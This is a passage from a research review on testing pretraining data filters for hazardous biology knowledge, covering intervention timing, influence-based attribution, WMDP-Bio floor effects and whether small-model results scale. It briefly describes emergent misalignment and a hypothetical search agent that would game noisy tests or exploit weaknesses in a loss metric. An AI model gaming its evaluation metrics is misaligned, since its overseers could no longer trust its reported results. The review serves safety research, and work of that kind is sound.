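Tice and colleagues conclude that interventions in the final 10% of base-model training capture most of the alignment benefit. This is clearly true of the base models, where late additions had a larger effect than additions throughout training. After post-training, the midtraining variant kept about half of the full benefit without a system prompt, and about four fifths when the prompt told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Continued pretraining kept about nine tenths even without a prompt, and that training stage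 costs about $50 by the rule above. Post-training each variant costs more, since the supervised fine-tuning alone covers about 4 billion tokens.

The results for text about AIs behaving badly are a reason not to rely on late tests. Adding this text late in training made the post-trained model more misaligned than the baseline, but adding it throughout made the model less misaligned than the baseline. A researcher who ran only the late test would have got the sign of the effect wrong for a model trained on such text from the start. Geodesic suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove. That is only a guess, since there was one model per condition, though the gap is too large to ignore.

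The main evidence on earlier timing comes from *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*. The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, starting with text judged safe. They added harmful web text that a language model had rewritten as explanations of the harm or as refusals. They began adding it after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or never added it. In some versions they also inserted a special marker into harmful passages.

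Models that had seen the interventions from the beginning were the safest when the researchers used the marker at generation time, discarding continuations that the model predicted were likely to lead to it. Starting early also made it easier for a simple classifier to separate safe from harmful text using the model's internal activity. With ordinary text generation, starting after 20% or 60% of pretraining usually gave the safest base and instruction-tuned models. After further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics, starting at 0% or 20% was better. Models that started later also saw less of the rewritten text, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of timing from that of quantity, although safety did not rise steadily with quantity.

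This evidence does not contradict Geodesic's, because the latest start still left 240 billion tokens of training, far more than Geodesic's midtraining stage. The two studies also used different measures, harmful completions in one and choices in scenarios in the other. Both found that the best timing depends on what happens to the model afterwards. Researchers can therefore reasonably use a late test to choose between candidate texts, as long as they measure the result after post-training. A developer who intends to add the chosen text throughout pretraining should still run at least one full test.

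### Why removing text late is a poor test of a filter

Adding text late in training is a fair test of adding text because the developer can ship exactly what the researcher tested. Any change in the model's behaviour comes from the added text.

A filter applied only late in training may look useless even if it would have worked from the start, as the weak results of Rathi and Radford's late filters suggest. By the time midtraining starts, EleutherAI's model has trained on 500 billion tokens, including nearly all the hazardous biology in its web corpus. Filtering only the last 50 billion tokens stops the model from learning more hazardous biology, but by then it has already learned most of what it will retain.

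*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) defines the value of a change to the data as its effect on some measure, starting from a particular checkpoint with a particular data mixture and amount of training left. By this definition, a document that helped form an ability may have little value once the model has that ability. A late removal test measures this present value, so it can miss the past contribution that a filter developer wants to know about.

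Filtering only the final stage of training can still show an effect if that stage contains a lot of forget-domain data. EleutherAI chose a midtraining mixture that would raise WMDP-Bio scores and give the filters something to remove, so scientific papers made up 23% of its tokens. Even then, the test measures only what the last stage contributed, so a null result is almost no evidence about filtering from the start.

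Some researchers imitate data filtering by making a finished model unlearn a subject and seeing what else changes. This takes little compute, but unlearning is unreliable enough that Matlin and colleagues accept it only for screening candidates.

A better approach is to take a model pretrained on filtered data, continue its pretraining on the disputed text, and measure how much hazardous knowledge it gains. If it gains none from a class of documents that the filter removes, the filter could probably keep that class. EleutherAI has published its filtered models, so researchers can start from those for free. The method's weakness is that a short training run on concentrated virology text may teach a model more, or less, than the same documents would if scattered through a web corpus.

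### Estimating each document's effect without retraining

Data attribution aims to avoid most of the retraining. Ideally, a filter developer would know each document's leave-one-out effect, which is how the model would change if retrained without that document. Computing this directly takes one training run per document, or about 410 million runs for EleutherAI's pretraining corpus. *Under the Influence* (2026) calls this infeasible for large language models.

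Influence functions estimate the effect from a single trained model. Let g_z be the gradient of the loss on a training document z, which gives the direction in which changing the parameters would raise that loss fastest. Let g_q be the same for a test question q, n the number of training documents, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Removing z then changes the loss on q by about

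(1/n) × g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

A document scores high if learning from it moves the parameters in roughly the direction that improves the answer to the question. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so practical methods use approximations, often crude ones.

In *Bergson*, a paper on a software library for attribution, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy these approximations lose. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times on different subsets of the data, and compared the real changes with the predicted ones. MAGIC, which saves the state of the model during training and computes gradients back through the whole run, had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the real changes. SOURCE, which uses a few checkpoints, reached 0.39. EK-FAC and TrackStar, which need only the final model, reached 0.26 and 0.18. TrackStar, the least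 accurate, scales best to a large corpus because it compresses the gradients it stores. Quirke and colleagues suggest that a method like MAGIC may be most appropriate for filtering biosecurity knowledge, where accuracy matters most. But such methods need the intermediate checkpoints, which developers of open-weight models often don't release.

Most of these methods also assume that the effect of removing many documents is the sum of the effects of removing each one, which is a problem for filtering in particular. Suppose 50 papers describe the same laboratory technique. Removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each may get a low score, but removing all 50 could remove the model's knowledge of the technique. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) acknowledges that influence functions may miss this kind of redundancy. The team checked its scores by retraining a 67-million-parameter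 model 270 times with different groups of text removed, and said the same check would be infeasible for them at larger scale. By the rule above, 270 runs of EleutherAI's model would cost about $7.4 million.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the actual effects of filtering or reweighting a language model's data. The clearest pretraining example is a 2025 study of toxicity by Coalson and colleagues, which Matlin and colleagues discuss in detail. Coalson's team scored the training documents of a 160-million-parameter model by their influence on toxic outputs. Removing the top 10% of documents cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them cut it by 33% but made the model's general text prediction 21% worse.

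The team then scored individual tokens instead. It subtracted the influence those tokens had on harmless outputs, selected dense clusters of high-scoring tokens covering about 2% of the text, and penalised the model for learning to predict them. Toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten in models of up to one billion parameters, with fluency close to the baseline. Tokens chosen with the smallest model also worked for the larger ones. This is encouraging for experiments on small models, but the larger models trained on the same corpus the team had chosen the tokens from. Matlin and colleagues point out that the study does not show whether the method works on new text, or whether it beats a token classifier that needs little compute, once the compute for the influence scores is included.

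Most recent work on attribution for safety concerns fine-tuning, where datasets are small and retraining takes little compute. Much of it studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave much more widely. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced this behaviour, and that training on only the worst 10–20% could produce a more "evil" model than training on the full mixture. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traced one harmful behaviour in the open model OLMo 2 to some of the preference data used in its post-training, and filtering out those examples reduced the behaviour by 63%.

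These results are useful to a developer cleaning a fine-tuning set, but they don't yet give a rule for filtering a web corpus. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that the most influential examples differed from model to model, and it could not explain what made an example influential. Filtering with a rubric that scored how wrong and how assertive each example was worked less well than filtering with the influence scores.

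Quirke and colleagues tried attribution on hazardous knowledge, using the reversed test described above. They took EleutherAI's strongly filtered model and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from the hazardous papers behind WMDP-Bio. They used MAGIC to score every token by its contribution to the model's WMDP-Bio performance, removed the top 10% and trained again. Loss on the evaluation rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% of tokens at random. Random removal is an easy baseline to beat, and the experiment did not compare attribution with a classifier like Rathi and Radford's. The scores also seem to have been computed on the same questions used in the test, so some of the increase in loss may come from removing the answers to those particular questions.

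By the pricing rule, a fine-tuning run of that size takes about four H100-hours, not counting the extra work of attribution, so a research agent could do many of them. It could look for features that high-scoring tokens share, write them into a filter, and test the filter on hazardous text not used in the scoring. Matlin and colleagues propose a suitable standard for the result, that rules found through attribution should beat ordinary classifiers on new data when both get the same total compute. Nobody seems to have run that comparison for a safety filter.

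## Floor effects: why small models often cannot show that hazardous knowledge was removed

A proxy model can show that a filter works only if the same model, trained without the filter, has hazardous knowledge for the filter to remove. Small models have very little knowledge of weapons. When an unfiltered model already scores about as well as guessing, its score can barely fall, so a perfect filter gives nearly the same result as a useless one. Researchers call this a floor effect.

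### The arithmetic on WMDP-Bio

Guessing scores 25% on average on WMDP-Bio. Suppose a small unfiltered model scores 28%. A filter that removed everything the model knew about the subject would lower its score by 3 points.

The test has 1,273 questions, by the count in *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning that also uses it. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in its score, is

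SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

That gives a standard error of 1.26 points for the model at 28% and 1.21 points for one at 25%. The standard error of the difference between them is √(1.26² + 1.21²), or 1.75 points. Researchers usually require a difference of about twice its standard error before ruling out chance, which here means 3.4 points. Even a perfect filter would lower the score by only 3 points on average, from 28% to 25%.

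The table shows how often a test of this size would detect a filter's effect by that convention, for unfiltered models of different strength.

| Unfiltered score | Filter removes all the knowledge | Removes half | Removes a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 40% | 14% | 9% |
| 30% | 81% | 29% | 15% |
| 34% | over 99% | 69% | 37% |
| 40% | over 99% | 98% | 74% |
| 50% | over 99% | over 99% | 99% |

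If the unfiltered model scores 30%, a researcher can recognise a perfect filter most of the time. But researchers usually want to know which of two imperfect filters is better, and that takes an unfiltered score of 40% or more. The calculation treats the two models' answers as independent. Comparing the answers question by question can improve the odds of detecting a difference, depending on how often the models agree.

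### Anthropic's 33% reduction

Chen and colleagues reported that accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The starting accuracy was close to the third row of the table. They called the fall a 33% reduction because they measured from chance (25%), which is the right choice. As a share of raw accuracy, the fall would be only 9%, and even a filter that removed all of the knowledge could not have reduced raw accuracy by more than 26%.

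Measuring from chance also magnifies the error, because it means dividing by the unfiltered model's small margin over guessing, here 8.7 points. With 0.4 points of error on each accuracy, the reduction is 33% give or take about 5.5 percentage points, which is still informative. For the model at 28%, the margin is only 3 points, and a filter that did nothing would appear to remove a third or more of the model's knowledge in nearly three tests out of ten.

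The post does not define its ±0.4. The figure is too small to be the sampling error computed above, which would fall to 0.4 points only with about 14,000 questions. The whole WMDP benchmark has 3,668, more than half of them on cybersecurity. The figure may be variation between training runs, which would be unusually useful because most teams in this literature train one model per condition. It may also be variation between prompts, which would not show whether a second training run would give the same result.

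The 33% also comes from only one of several filtering thresholds. Chen and colleagues seem to have picked that threshold using the same tests they report, which tends to make a result look slightly better. Filtering lowered mathematics scores at some thresholds and raised them at others, which suggests that the scores are noisy. Noise may also explain why the two-step filter slightly raised the CBRN score. That filter clearly did not do what the team wanted, but such a small rise is weak evidence that it added any hazardous knowledge.

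### How large the model had to be

Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried the smaller ones on medical question benchmarks. The unfiltered models were too weak to tell whether filtering had helped. Even the 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly when trained on FineWeb, a general web corpus, so the team switched to FineWeb-Edu, a selection of its educational pages. They report question results only for the largest models and report loss for the smaller ones.

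EleutherAI avoided the problem by training a 6.9-billion-parameter model that scored above 50% on WMDP-Bio. The best filters lowered that score by about 13 points, more than six times the standard error of the difference.

A small model can also score at the floor because it cannot handle the test's format, even if it has some of the knowledge being tested. Before testing their largest models, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned them on 122,000 multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Accuracy on unseen questions of the same kinds rose from 23% to 66%. The fine-tuning set was far too small to have taught the models most of the tested material, so they must already have had abilities that the format had hidden. To address this problem, EleutherAI used Flan, a large collection of worked tasks that includes many multiple-choice ones, for about a sixth of its midtraining data. It also checked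 its result by fine-tuning finished models on another 98,764 multiple-choice documents. Scores rose by about 2 points for both the filtered and the unfiltered model, so the gap stayed at nearly 10 points.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* gives the clearest evidence of the model size at which an effect becomes visible, because it reports three kinds of test on models trained at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering out viral proteins raised the loss on viral proteins at every size. At 150 million parameters and above, it also reduced the models' ability to predict which distant parts of a viral protein touch each other. The hardest test was ranking mutations by how much they change a protein's function, and filtering caused a statistically significant drop in performance only at 650 million and 3 billion parameters.

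The reason is probably a floor effect. From the smallest model size to the largest, the unfiltered models' rank correlation with laboratory measurements on viral proteins rose by 0.196, while the filtered models' rose by only 0.071. Judging from the reported figures, the smallest unfiltered model had a correlation below 0.1, where zero means no ability. The viral part of this test also had only 31 laboratory datasets, compared with 5,161 protein sequences for the loss measurement, so a small effect would have been hard to detect anyway.

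Within a single model, too, filtering generally did more damage on the viral families that the unfiltered model predicted better. At 3 billion parameters, most of the damage was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV and the one that the unfiltered model predicted best. For the family that includes influenza, filtering had almost no effect on mutation ranking. The filter may have failed for influenza, or the unfiltered model may have known too little about influenza for removal to show, and this test cannot distinguish between the two.

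### Shortcuts on WMDP-Bio

The arithmetic so far assumes that a model without the relevant knowledge scores 25%. On WMDP-Bio it can score much higher, because the answer options often reveal which one is correct. EleutherAI found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. It then gave three larger open models the options without the questions, and they scored between 50% and 55%. An unfiltered model's score of 50% therefore suggests less knowledge than it would if the baseline were 25%.

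EleutherAI set aside the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly without seeing them, and kept the other 868 as a "robust" set.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist only ("strong" filter) | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Classifier added in midtraining ("weak" filter) | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

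The strong filter's scores on the two subsets imply 39.3% overall, not the 39.9% EleutherAI reports, but the difference is too small to matter here.

The strong filter looks better by 1.3 points on all questions, but the weak filter looks better by 0.8 points on the robust set. Both gaps are within the noise, and the strong filter's apparent lead comes entirely from questions that a model can answer without reading them. An agent that chose between these filters using the full test would have been choosing mostly on the models' test-taking skill.

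The shortcut questions also measure some knowledge of biology. The strong filter lowered accuracy on them by 24 points, compared with 8.5 on the robust set. If guessing from the options needed only general test-taking skill, removing biology text should hardly have affected it. Knowledge of biology probably helps a model reject some false options. Relative to its standard error, the effect is about twice as large on the 405 discarded questions as on the 868 that remain. The robust set is a more trustworthy test, but using it alone loses some of the signal that is most needed when testing a small model.

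The cloze format gives the model the question without the answer options. The researcher computes the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable as the model's choice. The model cannot compare the options, and it needs no practice with the multiple-choice format, so the method works on a base model. EleutherAI dropped 197 questions that make no sense without visible options, such as those with "all of the above", which left 1,076.

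Scores are much lower on the cloze version than on the ordinary test. EleutherAI's unfiltered model got 36.3% on the cloze version, and the filtered models scored at about chance. Llama 3.1 8B, a stronger open model from Meta, fell from 72.4% on the ordinary test to 46.3% on the cloze version. Google's Gemma 3 4B beat EleutherAI's unfiltered model by 8 points on the ordinary test but only matched it on the cloze version. The cloze format therefore makes a fall in score easier to interpret but leaves less room for one. A proxy that scores far enough above chance on the ordinary test to show a fall may not do so on the cloze version.

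Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to knowledge. EleutherAI had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers to include false information, then trained filtered models on the result to try to confuse them. The models' test scores often rose instead. EleutherAI suspects that the biology-like text made the models better at exploiting the tests, although some true facts may also have survived the rewriting.

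### Loss instead of accuracy

A multiple-choice question yields one right or wrong answer, while loss measures, on a continuous scale, how well the model predicted every token of a passage. A few thousand documents therefore provide millions of graded measurements, which is why the effect of filtering was visible in loss even in the protein study's smallest model.

Loss can also distinguish between filters when question tests cannot. Rathi and Radford's document-filtered and token-filtered models both scored near chance on two medical exams, so the exams could not show whether one model knew less than the other. Rathi and Radford therefore plotted the unfiltered models' loss on medical papers against training compute, and read off how much compute an unfiltered model would need to do as badly as each filtered one. The filtered model's training compute divided by that amount is the effective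 compute slowdown. It was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal. The models' open-ended answers showed the same ordering, so the difference was real.

A rise in loss is hard to interpret. A model may predict a medical paper badly because it never learned the facts, or because it has not seen the abbreviations and stock phrases that medical papers use. Only the missing facts would matter to someone trying to misuse it. In the protein models below 650 million parameters, filtering raised the loss without a significant effect on mutation ranking. Those models may have had no ability to rank mutations in the first place, or a moderate rise in loss may not affect that ability. It is unclear from the data which explanation is right.

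Loss as a test also favours loss masking over other methods, because masking acts directly on the quantity being measured. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this, and for that reason they used question tests on their largest models. They do not discuss a second problem, which is that they cleaned their medical test papers with the same autoencoder labels from which they had built the filter. The test therefore gives most weight to the tokens that the filter was designed to catch, and medical knowledge that the labels miss could remain in the model and barely affect the loss. An agent told to raise this loss would have a strong incentive to exploit both weaknesses.

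### Medicine as a stand-in, and richer corpora

Rathi and Radford chose medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. Medical text is abundant, and public medical exams already exist. Medicine is also closely related to biology, which the model should still know, much as weapons knowledge is closely related to ordinary science.

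The researchers largely defined medicine, the forget domain, by the three question sets they used as tests. It included symptoms, treatments, immunology, virology and other topics that appear in those sets, but not psychiatry, public health or pregnancy. This makes sense for an experiment, because the results would be confusing if the filter and the test covered different topics. But a biosecurity team has to decide what is dangerous first and then find out whether its test covers it.

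FineWeb-Edu also helped raise the models' scores above the floor. These two choices saved a lot of compute. Rathi and Radford's figures imply about 20 training tokens per parameter, or 36 billion tokens for the 1.8-billion-parameter model. At EleutherAI's efficiency, such a run takes about 270 H100-hours and costs under $500, less than a fiftieth of the price of one of EleutherAI's own runs. A research agent with a modest budget could do dozens of them.

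No one has yet shown that the best kind of filter for medicine is also the best kind for weapons. Most documents in FineWeb-Edu contained some medical text, while hazardous biology was rare in EleutherAI's web corpus. The same medical facts appear in thousands of places, so a filter has to be thorough to remove them. A hazardous laboratory technique may appear in only a few dozen papers, so missing one matters more. Medicine is also easy to recognise, and a classifier that finds it reliably may do worse on a protocol that reads like ordinary microbiology. A result on medicine could therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic about filtering for weapons.

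Enriching the corpus with documents from the real forget domain avoids the need for a substitute subject, but it makes that domain's share of the corpus unrealistically large. The large share of scientific papers in EleutherAI's midtraining data probably made the measured benefit of filtering larger than it would have been on an ordinary mixture. On the other hand, a filter that misses 2% of hazardous documents lets through ten times as many when the corpus contains ten times as many. Enrichment works well for ranking filters that make similar kinds of errors, but poorly for estimating how much safer a particular filter would make a deployed model.

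WMDP-Bio is a proxy for misuse risk, and EleutherAI notes that actual misuse may depend on abilities that no multiple-choice test measures, such as using tools or interpreting images. Even a score of 25% shows only that a model lacks some of the facts a weapons-maker would need.

### More questions, and paired comparison

Sampling error shrinks slowly as the test grows. A researcher needs about 3,400 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting complete removal from a baseline of 28%, and about 13,800 to have the same chance of detecting a filter that removes half the knowledge. Paying experts to write that many questions would be expensive. EleutherAI notes that WMDP's developers reported spending over $200,000 on its questions and accompanying documents.

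Language models can write questions for far less money. EleutherAI had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous papers and told it to avoid making the correct answer the longest. An agent could easily produce 14,000 this way. But if the questions come from the same papers that supplied the filter's labels, they will only test whether the model failed to learn what is in those papers, which is narrower than the whole subject.

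Paired comparison costs nothing. Both models answer the same questions, so the researcher can ignore those that both get right or both get wrong and look only at the rest. If d is the share of questions that exactly one model answers correctly, and g is the gap between the two scores, the standard error of the gap is

√((d − g²) / n)

For scores of 28% and 25%, independent answers would make d about 39%, and the standard error would be the same 1.75 points as before. If the models differed on only 20% of questions, the standard error would fall to 1.25 points, and a 3-point gap would become statistically significant. Pairing therefore helps more when the models agree more often. Two models that are mostly guessing will agree less often than two that know the subject, unless they share a habit such as preferring long answers, so pairing is likely to help least at the floor.

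Neither remedy deals with variation between training runs. With enough questions, a researcher can establish that one model scores lower than another and still not know whether the filter or the random starting point caused the difference. The protein team calculated paired standard errors but trained each model only once, and it concedes that this weakens its comparisons between sizes. Repeating the training would address the problem, but researchers can rarely afford to do so for anything larger than a small proxy if the model must score well above the floor.

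### What an automated search would do at the floor

A human researcher who sees a score fall from 28% to 26% will probably dismiss the change, but a search program will record an improvement and build on it. Suppose an agent tests 20 ineffective filters on proxies whose true score is 28%. If the errors are independent, the lowest score will average about 25.6%, and the agent will report that its best filter removed nearly four fifths of the hazardous knowledge. A filter that works could easily look worse in a single test.

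A search could exploit the test's format as well as noise. A filter that happened to discard exam papers and question-and-answer pages would make the model worse at multiple-choice tests in general, so its WMDP-Bio score would fall towards 25% even if the model still knew the biology. An automated search should by default include EleutherAI's control, which guards against this with little compute by having both models practise on the same harmless questions before the test.

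The search may also measure the drop in general ability from filtering more precisely than the gain in safety. Chen and colleagues used accuracy for CBRN questions but perplexity, a measure derived from loss, for prose and code. This is reasonable when a person looks at the graphs. In an automated search near the floor, however, these metrics would clearly show every small drop in general ability but hardly any of the gain in safety, so the search would tend to settle on filters that remove very little.

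Before comparing candidate filters, the agent should therefore check whether the proxy can show that a filter worked. It could train one model on unfiltered data and another with an extremely broad filter, such as one that drops all of biology. If the forget-domain score does not clearly fall, no subtler filter will produce a clear result at that model size, and the agent will have learned this in two runs. The table above suggests that a proxy needs to score about 40% on WMDP-Bio before it can distinguish between ordinary filters, and no published proxy that uses little enough compute for a long search has come near that. For hazardous biology, the search would therefore have to compare filters by loss, and the developer would have to test the best ones with questions on a much larger model.

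## Do small-model results carry over to large models?

Loss lets a researcher compare filters on models too small to answer questions about weapons. The comparison is useful only if it predicts what the filters will do to the much larger model that a developer intends to release. Results from a small model might correctly show that a filter works but misstate the size of its effect, or get both roughly right and still rank two filters in the wrong order. An automated search depends most on the ranking, because the agent will still choose the best filter if the small model understates every filter's effect tenfold but ranks them correctly.

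### Reading a slowdown off a loss curve

Loss is hard to compare across model sizes, because a larger model has lower loss on almost everything. The effective compute slowdown avoids this by converting loss into compute. When researchers plot the unfiltered models' forget-domain loss against training compute on logarithmic scales, the points fall roughly on a straight line. If C_f is the compute that went into the filtered model and C_u is the compute at which the line reaches the filtered model's loss, the slowdown is

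S = C_f / C_u

Suppose unfiltered models trained with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute have losses of 4.0, 3.2, 2.5 and 2.0. A filtered model trained with 1,000 units has a loss of 3.2. An unfiltered model reaches that loss with 10 units, so the slowdown is 1,000 / 10 = 100.

Small changes in loss make a large difference to S. If the unfiltered loss falls in proportion to C^−α, then

S = (L_f / L_u)^(1/α)

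where L_f is the filtered model's loss and L_u is the loss of an unfiltered model trained with the same compute. In the example α is 0.1, so a filtered loss only 10% higher would raise the slowdown from 100 to about 260.

Rathi and Radford gave every model the same number of training tokens per parameter, so compute grew with the square of model size. This lets us convert each slowdown into an equivalent model size. The slowdown of 30 from document filtering means that their 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical papers about as well as an unfiltered model of 330 million parameters would. The slowdown of over 7,000 from token removal corresponds to an unfiltered model of about 22 million parameters.

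The smallest model in the series had 61 million parameters, and the largest took only about 890 times as much compute. The 7,000-fold slowdown therefore seems to come from extending the line well below the smallest model. If the true line were 10% steeper, the same loss would give a slowdown of about 3,100. The measured points support a slowdown of more than about 900, which is still very large.

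### The effect grows with model size

Across the six model sizes that Rathi and Radford trained, the slowdown from both token and document filtering grew with size because the filtered models' loss on medical text fell more slowly as compute increased. If unfiltered loss falls with compute C as C^−α and filtered loss as C^−β, with β smaller than α, the slowdown grows in proportion to C^(1 − β/α). If β were half of α, 100 times the compute would multiply the slowdown by ten.

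*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range, with seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The training text was mostly educational web pages and code, plus four small specialist collections on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which together added 1%. The filtered model was trained on the virology collection but not the other three. As the models grew, the filtered model fell further behind the unfiltered one on the removed subjects, while the difference on the rest stayed small.

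Their measure is the compute ratio, the fraction of its training that the unfiltered model needed to reach the filtered model's loss. The inverse of this ratio resembles a slowdown, but it compares the filtered model with one partly trained model of the same size, whereas Rathi and Radford compare with a series of fully trained smaller models. The slowdowns are also much smaller. At 200 million parameters, a model that had learned none of the removed subjects in its main training had a ratio of 0.61, which corresponds to a slowdown of 1.6. Part of the reason is probably that each specialist collection was only 0.25% of the text, so the unfiltered model had learned little from it. A slowdown measured on one corpus and subject is therefore a poor predictor of the slowdown on another, even at the same model size.

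Roland and colleagues suggest a reason the gap widens. In a small model, most of the improvement on any subject comes from learning how language works in general, which a filtered model can learn from the remaining text. A larger model has already learned most of that, so more of its further improvement comes from facts about the subject, which filtering removes from the training data. They offer this as speculation, but it also fits the results from protein models.

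*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* gives the most detailed numbers. The table shows what happened when the team removed all viral proteins, and what changed when it also removed non-viral proteins with similar sequences. Loss is in nats (natural-log units). The mutation column shows the change in the correlation between the model's ranking of mutations and laboratory measurements.

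| Parameters | Added loss on viral proteins | Change in mutation ranking | Further loss from also removing similar non-viral proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | 0.0005 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | 0.0007 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | 0.012 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | 0.036 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | 0.086 |

On a geometric average, the unfiltered model gave the correct amino acid 0.6% more probability than the filtered one at 8 million parameters, and about 19% more at 3 billion. Both kinds of model improved with size, but the unfiltered ones improved faster on viral proteins. When ranking mutations in viral proteins, the filtered models gained only 36% as much from scaling up as the unfiltered models did, with a wide margin of error (13% to 60%), compared with 99% as much for non-viral proteins.

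These results are fairly encouraging about whether a small model can show that a filter works. Filtering raised the loss on viral proteins even at 8 million parameters. The loss on non-viral proteins stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered model's at every size, so the small side effects seen in the smallest models carried over to the larger ones. But the benefit was 29 times larger at 3 billion parameters than at 8 million, so the smallest models were a poor guide to its size.

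Shortening the training run also reduces the measured effect of a filter. The protein team trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens, while the other two teams gave larger models more data. At 650 million parameters, the added loss from the broadest filter grew from 0.058 nats after 25,000 training steps to 0.147 after 150,000. A small, briefly trained proxy will understate a filter's effect for both reasons.

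An average can also grow with model size without being much use for judging a particular danger. Retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the added loss at 3 billion parameters and were the only family where the team could be confident of any damage to mutation ranking, so a developer worried about influenza could not have learned much from the overall trend.

### Whether small models rank filters correctly

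Researchers can use small models to distinguish between filters that differ greatly. Token filtering beat document filtering at every size that Rathi and Radford trained. In the protein-model experiments, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest and caused a larger loss on viral proteins at every size trained with both filters, from 8 million to 650 million parameters.

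Similar filters are harder to rank, as the last column of the table shows. Adding similar non-viral proteins to the filter made no statistically significant difference at 8 or 35 million parameters, but at 3 billion it increased the effect on loss by about half. An agent working with the small models would have concluded that the addition was useless and probably dropped it, because the broader filter removed 4.8% of the corpus instead of 0.9%. The small-model estimates ranked the two filters in the same order as the large-model estimates, but the differences were too small for a search to rely on. Each model was trained only once, so even the clearer differences include some unknown effect of the random starting point.

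The best threshold may also depend on model size. Rathi and Radford's stricter thresholds helped only when the model was large enough, because a small model needs more examples to learn the same thing, so losing ordinary text harms it more. An agent that tunes the threshold on a small proxy model will therefore tend to choose a looser filter than is best for the large model.

The comparisons between classifiers are closest to what an agent would search over, but they leave the question open. When Rathi and Radford tested whether better classifiers make better filters, they summarised each classifier's results across all model sizes in a single number. That number doesn't show whether the classifiers ranked the same at 61 million parameters as at 521 million. They did find that classifiers trained on coarser labels, though only slightly worse as filters, scaled worse than the one trained on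 token labels. A small gap between two classifiers in a proxy could therefore widen in the full run.

A direct test would not cost much on a harmless subject such as medicine. Researchers could train one model per filter for ten medical filters at 521 million parameters, repeat this at 1.8 billion, and compare how the filters rank at each size. At EleutherAI's training efficiency and 20 tokens per parameter, each model would take about 22 H100-hours at the smaller size and 270 at the larger. The total would be about 2,900 H100-hours, or roughly $5,100 at $1.75 an hour, not counting the cost of the filters. Training every model twice would double the price and show how often two runs with the same filter differ. The ten filters should include several of similar quality, since existing evidence already suggests that small models can be used to rule out bad filters.

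### Why a larger model might behave differently

Large models may learn from the few documents that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford suggest that scaling could be "U-shaped", with filtering working better as models grow until they are capable enough to learn a dangerous ability from a few examples. The amount of missed text also grows with the corpus. Suppose 1% of the text is hazardous and the filter misses 2% of that hazardous text. An unfiltered model trained on 36 billion tokens, the size of Rathi and Radford's largest run, would train on 360 million hazardous tokens. A filtered model trained on the 23.8 trillion tokens that Reflection used for Beam would train on 4.8 billion, or 13 times as many. The real figure would be lower because the supply of distinct hazardous papers is limited, but the large model could still train on more of them than the small, unfiltered one.

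The medical text that the filter missed taught Rathi and Radford's models surprisingly little. Their classifier disagreed with its labels on about a tenth of tokens, so perhaps a tenth of the medical tokens got through. If those tokens had taught as much as ordinary medical text, the filtered model would have known at least as much as an unfiltered model trained on a tenth of the data. Since compute grew with the square of the data, the slowdown would have been at most about 100-fold. The slowdown from token removal was much larger. The missed tokens may have been mostly borderline cases, or may have taught little because the filter had removed the words around them. This result may not apply to document filters, because a document filter that misses a laboratory protocol leaves the whole protocol in the data.

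Roland and colleagues tested the effect of missed text more directly, but only at 400 million parameters. When they left half the specialist documents unlabelled, so that the filter missed them, the filtered model lost little on the removed subjects, with a compute ratio of 0.85. Their scaling runs assumed that the developer knew which collection every specialist document came from, so those runs don't show how the effect of classifier errors changes with scale. The favourable trend up to 5 billion parameters is evidence about accurate removal of whole collections, and it might not hold for a filter with a weak classifier.

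A larger model may also infer a removed fact from related ones. The protein results are good evidence of this, because removing similar non-viral proteins barely affected small models but substantially affected large ones. Evidently, only the larger models had learned something about viruses from those proteins. But narrower filters at 650 million parameters mostly hurt performance on the viral families they removed, so learning about the remaining families did not make up for the missing ones. For text, the equivalent problem is a model that works out a hazardous procedure from ordinary microbiology. A proxy that cannot make that inference would make ordinary microbiology look safe to keep.

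Some abilities don't appear until a model reaches a certain size. In the protein models, filtering raised loss even at sizes too small for it to affect mutation ranking, and this rise was a good predictor of the effect at larger sizes. It is unclear whether loss on biology papers would also predict the effect on skills such as planning an experiment or correcting a failed one, which the small language models in these studies could not perform.

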